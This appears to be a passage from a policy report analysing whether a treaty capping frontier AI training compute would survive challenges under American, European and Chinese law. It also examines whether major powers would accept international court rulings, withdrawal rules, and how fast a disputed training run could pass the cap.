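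Scher and colleagues model their ban on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. They admit that the constitutionality of this "born secret" rule is unresolved. Only one case, *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), tested it directly. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that information this destructive could end everyone's lives and, with them, the right to speak. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled.

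A ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend than the order in *The Progressive*. By 1979 people knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher observed in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Better evidence might persuade a judge that the danger was real, but it would still be hard to show that the danger was immediate. For example, a paper on a more efficient training algorithm might contribute to a dangerous model three years later, after many other people had improved the method.

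Two cases about encryption show how judges might treat computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence, according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on his source code, the version that people write and read. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but added that judges should consider what the code can do. Since then courts have often upheld limits on software because of its function, including a ban on distributing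 a program that unlocked DVDs.

A paper that explains an algorithm is therefore almost certainly protected, working code is partly protected, and a finished model's weights probably have the least protection. The government has four ways to pursue the aim of Article VIII with less risk:

- It can ban the experiment and leave the paper alone. A large training run is mostly conduct, and the cap already limits it.
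- It can stop paying for the research. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, and the government has far more freedom over its own grants than over what private scientists publish.
- It can hire the researchers and require secrecy by contract. The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in 1980 against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission.
- It can license the release of models. Mark and Scher think this would survive if the law set clear standards, required a prompt decision, allowed an appeal to a court and made the government justify a refusal.

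The drafts do not yet meet those conditions. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a request to train is approved if the international agency does not answer within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period without limit. Only governments can appeal against the delay, and only to the agency's own leadership. Scher and colleagues set no deadline for the American and Chinese inspectors who must approve each monitored run. This may not matter, because on most views training is hardly speech. But if a court treated permission to train as permission to speak, either procedure would probably fail.

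### Taking chips or switching them off

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers challenged a programme to stabilise prices, which in one season had required them to hand over 47 per cent of their crop. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay for goods it takes, just as it must for land. If the United States made owners surrender their chips, it would owe them the market value. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have cost roughly $3.1 billion.

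That would be expensive but lawful. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that judges should not block a taking if the owner can sue for payment afterwards. Congress would need to provide the money, and might hesitate.

Owners would have a weaker claim to compensation if their chips were switched off rather than seized, because they would still have them. In 1942 the US government closed most gold mines to release miners and equipment for the war. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. Under the draft, large data centres would stay in private hands and could go on running existing models, which weakens a claim further. An owner would have a better case if the technical body could not verify what the chips were doing and ordered them off for years. Judges would then weigh the loss, what the owner could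 reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action, and the outcome of that test is notoriously hard to predict.

Requiring a company to admit inspectors could also be a taking. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule took the owners' right to keep people out. It exempted ordinary health and safety inspections, and access that the government requires in return for a licence, provided the access relates to the licensed activity and is proportionate. An AI inspection law should fit within these exemptions if it is written as a safety measure.

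The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property too, in a case where Monsanto objected to the disclosure of its pesticide data. Article IV of the draft requires developers to report all their training code and give supervised access to all their data. If an inspector leaked an algorithm, the company might claim compensation from the US government and from whoever used it.

### Limits that change after ratification

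An American developer could object to the Director-General's emergency power over the training threshold, because Congress makes the law in the United States and cannot hand that task to an international official.

The closest case is *NRDC v. EPA*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2006. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had agreed at a meeting how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, each country could keep using. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more than that. The judges held that decisions the parties made after the treaty were political commitments, which American courts could not enforce as law. They said that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems, but did not resolve them.

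Suppose the Director-General cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP while an American developer was halfway through a training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the reasoning in *NRDC*, the developer could lawfully continue until an American authority adopted the new limit. The United States might meanwhile be in breach of the agreement, much as it was in breach of its international obligations in *Medellín*.

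The best solution is for Congress to let a federal agency adopt each change. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Court held that Congress had given the agency enough guidance, and that the agency could rely on a private company's calculations because it kept the final say. An AI agency could probably rely on an international body's calculations in the same way. Mark and Scher think courts would require a new law from Congress for powers this important, and worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. Agencies can skip the usual public consultation for good cause or in foreign affairs, but judges read both exceptions narrowly. Congress could reduce the risk by writing an emergency procedure into the law.

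### Duties that fall on the states

Federalism is a smaller obstacle than it looks. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Missouri argued that only states could regulate the hunting of migratory birds. The Supreme Court held that Congress could pass a law to carry out a valid treaty with Britain on the subject, even if it could not have passed the same law without the treaty.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) made the position less certain. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car, door knob and mailbox of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. Prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices ruled for Bond, six of them because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered local crimes like hers. The other three would have limited the treaty power. A law on AI training should therefore say plainly whom it covers.

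Congress would seldom need the treaty-based power recognised in *Missouri v. Holland*, because it already has broad power over interstate commerce. A firmer limit is that Congress cannot order state officials to enforce a federal programme, as the Supreme Court held in 1997 in a case about background checks on gun buyers. The federal government therefore could not require the Texas police to search for undeclared chips. It could send federal agents or pay Texas to help, and it could apply the same cap to a state university as to a private company.

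### Who can commit the United States

The president could submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, ask both houses to approve it by simple majorities, or sign it on his own authority. A treaty is legally safest, but the required two-thirds vote in the Senate is hard to win. Approval by both houses has strong precedents. Congress approved American membership in the World Trade Organization this way in 1994, and the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missile launchers in 1972.

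An agreement made on the president's authority alone would be weak, because he could promise to share information or to restrict chip exports under existing law, but he could not make prohibited AI training a crime. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without Congress's authority, and in February 2026 it held that an emergency-powers law did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. A federal law from 1961 also restricts agreements that would limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" unless the Senate or Congress approves them. Lawyers would argue about whether an AI model is an armament, and an agreement that covered military data centres would probably raise that question immediately.

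### The European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects much the same interests, including privacy, property, the freedom to run a business and, in Article 13, scientific research. But under Article 52 lawmakers may limit these rights if the limit is set out in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. A European court would therefore weigh a research ban against its purpose, while an American court would start by presuming that a ban on publication is invalid.

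Inspections are easier in the EU than in the United States. The European Commission raids companies suspected of running cartels, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2015 that the Commission does not need a judge's permission first, because the company can fully challenge the raid afterwards. National law may still require a warrant if the company resists.

A dispute over bird flu research suggests that European courts might allow some control of publication. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, had made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before he published his method. He received one but challenged the requirement, and a Dutch court upheld it in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it remains unsettled whether the government can require such a licence.

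Personal data could be the larger problem. In 2017 the Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger records because it did not protect travellers' data well enough. In May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely without adequate protection. A Chinese inspector who logged in from Beijing to check a French developer's training data would meet the same objection. The objection would be weaker if she read the data on a screen in Paris and took nothing away.

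The EU also protects the autonomy of its legal system, as Opinion 2/13 showed. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by taking Britain, then also a member state, to an international tribunal over pollution from the Sellafield nuclear site, because much of the dispute concerned EU rules. Member states that used an AI tribunal against each other would also risk breaking EU law unless the agreement reserved such cases for the EU's court.

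Finally, EU member states keep sole responsibility for national security, so an agreement that covered military computing would probably need ratification by the EU and all 27 states. The EU's trade agreement with Canada also needed this. Governments signed it in 2016, and several national parliaments had still not ratified it nine years later. Later changes would be slow as well. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify the riskiest models. The Commission can change it, but Parliament and the member governments normally have three months to object, so a 30-day emergency cut to the threshold would expire before that period ended.

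### China

China's constitution also protects speech (Article 35), property (Article 13) and scientific research (Article 47). Article 51 forbids citizens to use their rights in ways that harm the interests of the state or society. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, and in 2016 the Supreme People's Court told judges not to cite the constitution as the basis for a judgment. A Chinese developer therefore has no realistic way to get a treaty duty blocked in court.

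Under Article 67 of China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, interprets the constitution, supervises its enforcement and decides whether to ratify important treaties. A 1990 law on treaty-making requires its approval for any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law, as a frontier AI agreement probably would. For example, the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to get government permission before giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies. But the Standing Committee can amend such laws itself.

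The obstacle is more likely to be political, because the Communist Party leads all these institutions. The Standing Committee would almost certainly approve the agreement if the Party's leaders wanted it, but it could wait indefinitely if they did not. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has never ratified it.

This makes a Chinese promise less likely to be blocked by a judge than an American one, but more dependent on the leadership's continued support. Under China's Foreign Relations Law of 2023, treaties must not conflict with the constitution, and carrying them out must not harm sovereignty, security or the public interest. The government could cite these conditions to refuse almost any inspection. Other parties could not easily test such a claim, because the body that interprets the constitution also approved the treaty. The illustrative clause set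 out earlier would need adjusting for this, because it requires the neutral experts to accept the rulings of a party's highest court.

### The duties in order of risk

The duties below are ranked from least to most exposed to a court challenge. The ranking is based mainly on American law, where the risk is greatest, and assumes that Congress has approved the agreement and that federal officials enforce it. The order is a matter of judgement, especially for the duties in the middle.

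1. **Registering chips and reporting training runs.** Governments demand records from businesses all the time. The main risk is a claim for leaked trade secrets.
2. **The training cap.** It limits a physical process, whatever the model is for. The argument from the newspaper tax is respectable but would probably fail.
3. **Inspections with a warrant.** *Barlow's* shows how to do this lawfully. Challenge inspections carry more risk if American law again requires evidence of a crime, as it does for chemical sites.
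4. **Surrender or shutdown of chips.** Owners would sue, and some would win, but they would usually win money and the chips would stay off.
5. **Permanent monitoring without a warrant.** This depends on whether judges accept data centres as a closely regulated industry, and *Patel* makes that doubtful.
6. **Licensing the release of models.** A careful law could survive. The procedures in the present drafts lack deadlines and appeals to a court.
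7. **Compulsory interviews and tracking of researchers.** Immunity would solve part of the problem with interviews. Routine location tracking would probably fail.
8. **Automatic changes by an international body.** American courts would probably refuse to enforce a new threshold until a domestic authority adopted it. This ranks high because the drafts rely on speed, although an agency with emergency powers could remove most of the risk.
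9. **Bans on publishing and teaching research.** Here the objection goes to the purpose of the duty, so better procedure would not cure it. The government's only direct precedent is one trial judge's order about the hydrogen bomb, which no higher court ever reviewed.

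## Whether the leading AI states would accept and obey outside rulings

Even an agreement that avoided every constitutional problem would still need its most powerful members to accept an outsider's decision. Each government would have to decide before joining whether to let a court or tribunal judge it at all and, if it later lost a case, whether to obey the ruling.

States that accept a court's jurisdiction do not always obey its rulings, and states that reject it sometimes do much of what was ordered. The United States had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over consular disputes, but Arizona still executed Walter LaGrand against the Court's order. Russia refused to take part in the arbitration over the Greenpeace ship it seized in 2013, but it released the ship and crew, and in 2019 paid the Netherlands €2.7 million to settle the claim.

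### Who has consented to what

A standing declaration at the International Court of Justice is the broadest consent a state can give in advance. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has one.

| | Standing declaration | Other signs of its attitude |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None since 1986 | Left the optional protocols on consular disputes (2005) and diplomatic disputes (2018) |
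| China | None; in 1972 Beijing disowned the one that the previous Chinese government had made | Usually excludes the Court when it joins a treaty with a compromissory clause |
| Russia | None | Accepts the Court under several human rights treaties |
| European Union | Cannot file one, because only states can appear in the Court's cases | 23 of its 27 members have filed one; Croatia, the Czech Republic, France and Slovenia have not |
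| United Kingdom | Yes, revised in 2017 | Excludes most claims about nuclear weapons |
| India | Yes, revised in 2019 | Excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries and those connected with armed conflict or national security |

These declarations would not matter under a frontier AI agreement with its own compromissory clause. They mainly show what governments choose when nobody offers them anything in return.

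Britain rewrote its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after the Marshall Islands sued it over the nuclear arms race. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had once tested nuclear weapons, accused Britain in 2014 of failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case. According to the court's *Nuclear Arms and Disarmament (Judgment)* (2016), statements that the Marshall Islands had made at two international conferences were not enough to establish a dispute with Britain. A government that suspects another of exceeding a training cap should therefore accuse it directly, in writing, before going to court.

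In February 2017 Duncan, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the government had amended Britain's declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (Duncan, 2017, *International Court of Justice*). The declaration now excludes claims about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also accepted the Court's jurisdiction and joined the case (International Court of Justice, 2017, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*). Duncan argued that Britain's conduct could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation", Inside Story reported. An American president could make the same argument about a cap on AI and refuse to let judges examine American training runs unless they could also examine Chinese ones.

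Two other terms in the text published by the UK government (2017) weaken the British consent further. A claimant must give Britain six months' written notice before suing, and Britain can add new exclusions with immediate effect, so it would have six months to exclude a claim it did not like. Latvia adopted a similar declaration in 2019, and Canada did so in 2023, two months after Iran sued it.

India's declaration excludes disputes about a multilateral treaty unless every party to the treaty is also a party to the case, or India specially agrees. In an agreement with fifty members, a case would almost never include them all. In arbitration, India accepted a 2014 award that gave Bangladesh about three-quarters of a disputed area in the Bay of Bengal, but it has boycotted a case that Pakistan started under their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers.

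Most EU members are more willing. The Council of Europe's *Compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2017) counted 27 acceptances among the organisation's 47 member states, most of them from EU countries. Germany's acceptance, however, excludes disputes about sending its armed forces abroad. If the EU itself joined a frontier AI agreement, other parties would need an arbitral tribunal or a special court to bring a claim against it. The EU has already accepted such compulsory procedures at the World Trade Organization and under the Law of the Sea Convention.

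A state's consent can also remain in force after its attitude to the Court changes. In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union withdrew its objections to the Court's jurisdiction under six human rights treaties. Georgia and Ukraine later used two of those treaties to sue Russia. The United States, however, has tended to withdraw its consent when it is sued. In October 2018, it announced its withdrawal from the protocol on diplomatic disputes, days after Palestine sued it for moving its embassy to Jerusalem.

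The United States, China and Russia all accepted compulsory rulings on trade when they joined the World Trade Organization, though they have refused them elsewhere. They wanted access to markets, and membership required them to accept the dispute system. A frontier AI agreement would have to offer them something they wanted as much, presumably confidence that their rivals were observing the cap.

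### What Washington and Beijing said in autumn 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government was publicly offering to let outsiders judge its AI programme. In September 2026 David Sacks, a senior adviser to President Trump, said China had already rejected a slowdown and that it would be impossible to check whether Beijing kept a promise on AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

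If Sacks is right, a council could not judge a secret training run any better than a court could, so his claim is an objection to any cap, whoever settles the disputes. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, concedes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. She would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government would find it rational to comply.

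Chinese statements were slightly more favorable to talks, though not to outside rulings. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. The Associated Press reported that a social media account linked to Chinese state media set the condition that the United States first show that its safety rules worked equally well on American companies.

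The two governments had just begun talking, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

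The incident channel could also produce disputes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into a website in the other country. But if China said that the United States should have reported such a break-in and the United States disagreed, they could presumably settle the matter only through diplomacy.

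Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks planned for that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In his published remarks, Xi called more generally for AI always to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

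VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or which operations it covered. A spoken promise can bind a state, but judges would have to establish what Trump and Xi had said before deciding whether either had broken it.

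KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. This was a real change, because he had spent the year arguing that regulation would help China. But on the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would probably include a compulsory AI court.

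### Nicaragua against the United States

In the best-known case of a great power defying the Court, the United States had accepted its jurisdiction for 38 years. In the early 1980s the United States was arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and the CIA had mines laid in the country's harbours. On 6 April 1984, having learned that Nicaragua was about to sue, the United States announced that its standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction would not cover disputes with Central American countries for the next two years. Nicaragua sued three days later.

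The American declaration required six months' notice to end it, so the judges held that this sudden change could not stop the case. Under the terms Britain adopted in 2017, the same change would probably have stopped it.

In May 1984 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to stop interfering with Nicaragua's ports, including by mining them. The mining ended that spring, but the Senate had already voted 84–12 against funding it, so the order may not have been the reason. After losing on jurisdiction in November, the United States withdrew from the case. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

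The judges continued without the United States. The American declaration had a version of India's exclusion for multilateral treaties, so they could not base their ruling on the UN Charter. They relied instead on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, which also forbid the use of force. Customary law has no cap on AI training, so if a similar exclusion kept the frontier AI agreement out of a case, the judges would have no cap to apply.

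On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to stop its unlawful acts against Nicaragua and pay compensation. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year. The United States vetoed two Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply, and it never paid. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinista government and elected one that Washington favoured, which dropped the claim in 1991.

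The United States did accept the Court in another dispute. In October 1984, while the Nicaragua case was under way, a chamber of the Court divided the Gulf of Maine between the United States and Canada. Both governments had asked it to do so, and both accepted the line. Fishermen lost income, but neither country thought its security was at risk.

### The Philippines against China

The Law of the Sea Convention obliges its members to accept arbitration of many disputes, and China joined it in 1996. Ten years later China used its right to exclude disputes about sea boundaries and military activities. The Philippines designed its 2013 case to avoid both exclusions. It asked what rights China could claim in the South China Sea under the Convention, without asking who owned the reefs and rocks there or where the boundary ran.

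China returned the Philippines' claim and refused to appoint an arbitrator, so the president of the tribunal in Hamburg appointed one. Five arbitrators heard the case without China. On 12 July 2016 they ruled unanimously that the Convention had replaced any historic rights China had to the fish, oil and gas inside the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had built an artificial island in an area where only the Philippines could authorise one.

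The arbitrators declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels around a grounded Philippine warship, because the military exclusion covered it. But they did rule on the artificial islands, because China had repeatedly described the building work there as civilian. If a frontier AI agreement had the same exclusion, a government that had publicly called a data centre civilian would struggle to call it military after someone complained.

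China declared the award null and void. It kept the islands and has since armed several of them. Filipino fishermen regained some access to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, after President Rodrigo Duterte set the award aside and sought better relations with Beijing, but that access depended on Chinese goodwill. Chinese coastguard ships later used water cannon against Philippine vessels there, and in September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

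Supporters of the award reply that it still had some effect. Other governments, including those of Indonesia and Vietnam, have since relied on the Convention in rejecting China's wider claims, and the United States has endorsed much of the ruling. Similarly, a ruling that China had broken an AI training cap could help persuade third countries to stop supplying chips even if China ignored it, though it would not recover the model.

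Graham Allison drew a harsher conclusion in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016), arguing that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international ruling that it thought infringed its sovereignty or security. Britain has since become a partial exception. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should give up the Chagos Islands, which include the British-American military base on Diego Garcia. Britain first dismissed the opinion as non-binding, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius while keeping control of the base for 99 years.

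### How often states obey

A few famous cases could give a misleading picture, so several scholars have tried to count how often states comply. In *Compliance with Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice since 1987* (2004), Colter Paulson examined whether, and how fully, each losing state had done what the Court required in the judgments that followed the Nicaragua case. Some states had been slow or had complied only in part, but he found no open defiance comparable to the American refusal of 1986.

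In *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams calculated that states had complied with roughly two-thirds of the Court's judgments since its creation. Their explanation does not assume that judges can force states to obey. Two neighbours may each prefer a slightly worse border to a permanent quarrel, and a ruling gives them one line that each can expect the other to respect.

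That explanation suits some AI disputes much better than others. The United States and China might each accept either counting later training towards the cap or leaving it out, as long as both followed the same rule. A judgment could settle which rule applied. But a government secretly training a forbidden model would not be looking for a shared rule, and it would gain nothing from a ruling that it should stop.

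In *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel studied a larger sample of attempts to settle claims to land, sea areas and rivers between 1816 and 2001, mostly in the Americas and Western Europe. They recorded whether both sides carried out the terms. States kept to binding decisions by international institutions more reliably than to agreements they had reached on their own. This is the best statistical evidence for courts, though none of the claims involved a technology that a company could copy quickly.

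Compliance seems to be weaker for the orders that would matter most in an AI case. Matei Alexianu's *Provisional, But Not (Always) Pointless* (2023) found that states complied with the International Court of Justice's provisional measures about half the time. One reason may be that such orders often arrive during a war or just before an execution, when a government has the strongest motive to carry on. A government would be in a similar position if one of its developers were partway through a large training run.

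All these figures have a selection bias, because states tend to submit disputes they could lose without much harm. Suppose two governments take nine disputes over fishing limits to court and obey all nine rulings, but keep a tenth, over a missile base, out of court. Their compliance rate is 100 per cent, but nobody knows whether either would have obeyed a ruling on the base.

Todd Allee and Paul Huth found evidence of this kind of selection in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), a study of territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995. Leaders were more likely to choose a court or tribunal when voters or political opponents would have punished them for making concessions in talks. Those leaders may already have been willing to give something up but wanted judges to take the blame. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about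 Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

The bias can also run the other way, because governments settle many easy disputes before anyone files a case, leaving the courts with the difficult ones. Nobody can use a two-thirds compliance rate to forecast compliance with rulings on a training cap without knowing which effect is larger. For AI, the bias that makes courts look more effective is probably stronger, because governments have mostly kept their central security interests away from judges, and a compulsory AI court would have to rule on those interests.

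### Whether independent judges make things worse

Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that states should prefer judges who depend on them. When two governments choose an arbitrator for a single dispute, she wants to satisfy both, because otherwise nobody will hire her again. A permanent judge with a fixed term can follow her own ideals or favour the interests of countries that are not in the case. In their view, states will then ignore her rulings and eventually stop bringing cases.

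Their evidence included the International Court of Justice's record. By their count, losing states usually complied when both sides had agreed to submit the dispute, but in only about 40 per cent of cases that rested on standing declarations. They treated the success of the European Union's court as a special case because its members were already building a political union.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005). They objected to how Posner and Yoo had classified tribunals and measured success, and pointed out that states had kept creating independent courts, which would be strange if such courts worked badly. In their view, governments want independent judges because a government's promise is more believable if it can't pick a friendly arbitrator after cheating. States can still restrain judges by writing the treaty narrowly,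 choosing whom to appoint and rewriting the rules after a bad decision.

Helfer and Slaughter have the stronger argument about the Court's compliance rates. The same 15 judges, with the same security of tenure, hear both the disputes that states agree to submit and those brought under compulsory jurisdiction, so the judges' personal independence cannot explain the difference in compliance. Posner and Yoo count compulsory jurisdiction as part of a court's independence, but states that agree to submit an existing dispute are also likely to have a milder one than states taken to court by an opponent. This selection effect could account for most of the gap.

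Posner and Yoo are more convincing about the most powerful states. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's fairly independent Appellate Body, while China accepted the interim arrangement with its agreed pool of arbitrators. Arbitrators from a list approved by both countries would therefore be a more realistic start for them than a permanent court. Smaller countries have more to gain from judges who do not depend on the United States or China for reappointment.

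### Leaving instead of obeying

A government that doesn't want to obey a ruling or openly defy it can try to leave the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how states might exit from a cap on training. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, that none of them can switch off another's chips, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under these conditions, he argues, governments are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little control, so members should be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

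Finke proposes four months' notice before a member leaves. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the data centre. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Most of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010 make a departing state wait longer, and four months falls at the 28th percentile of their notice periods.

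The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. The shorter period protects members against outsiders, but it also gives the other members less time to respond to a departure. If a government gave notice on the day it was accused of an illegal run, a court could perhaps issue provisional measures within four months, but it would be very unlikely to reach a judgment in that time.

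A court can still hear a case against a state that has withdrawn from the treaty giving the court jurisdiction, if the case was filed before the withdrawal took effect. In November 2012 the International Court of Justice awarded Nicaragua a large area of sea that Colombia had claimed. Eight days later Colombia gave notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, the treaty that let Nicaragua sue it. The withdrawal took effect a year after the notice. Nicaragua filed two more cases before then, the second on the last possible day, and in 2016 the Court held that it could hear both.

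The drafters of an AI agreement could easily undo this protection by accident. If a member could leave on four months' notice but an accuser had to negotiate for six months before suing, the accused could always leave before the accuser could sue. To prevent this, the negotiation period must be shorter than the notice period, or the court must keep its jurisdiction over anything a member did before it left.

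Omitting a withdrawal clause would not prevent departures. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party can leave if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Under Article 62, it can sometimes leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than any member. A court might well reject that argument, since the drafts already discuss the danger. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that political and economic changes and new environmental knowledge entitled it to end a treaty on dams on the Danube.

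North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later used its right to withdraw to escape inspectors. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste, and in March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision, but it gives nobody the power to judge whether the reasons are good enough. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

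North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and argued that only one day of its earlier notice period was left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council demanded that it retract the withdrawal. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. This has changed little in practice, because North Korea stayed out of the treaty and kept its weapons.

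A government that had secretly trained a model could repeat this sequence much faster by refusing an inspection, giving notice of withdrawal and keeping the model. Surrendering its chip clusters, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires, would limit future training but would not remove a finished model already copied to computers elsewhere. The other members could make the duty to delete the model continue after withdrawal, and agree in advance to cut off chip sales to the departing state until inspectors confirmed the deletion.

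## Speed, technical evidence and secrecy in a dispute over a training run

Suppose two members of a frontier AI agreement, A and B, disagree about a data centre in B. A's intelligence service believes the site is training a new model that will exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. B replies that the chips are only running an existing model for customers, which the agreement permits. The company that owns the site refuses to admit inspectors without a warrant.

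A's time to act depends on how many chips the company has. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100, and the company gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 2,000 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach the cap in about 14.5 days, while 20,000 chips need about 35 hours. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives B 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, so the larger site could pass the cap before B had acknowledged one.

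B's answer would not fully clear B either. Under the draft's definitions, any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which is capped at 10²³ FLOP. The 20,000 chips would exceed that cap in three and a half hours.

A might well spot the site with 20,000 chips, which leaves it the least time to act (35 hours), but never notice the one with 2,000. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10-megawatt estimate rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

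### How far the run gets under each procedure

The table assumes that A complains as soon as the run starts, but A would probably notice later, when the run was further along.

| Procedure | What A could get | Time after A's complaint | Run on 2,000 chips | Run on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Entry to the site | 1 day if the council approves an inspection at once; 6 days if A first waits for B's explanation and the council then approves at once | 7% or 41% complete | 69% complete or finished |
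| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Entry to an undeclared site | Up to 5 days, plus travel | About 35% complete | Finished |
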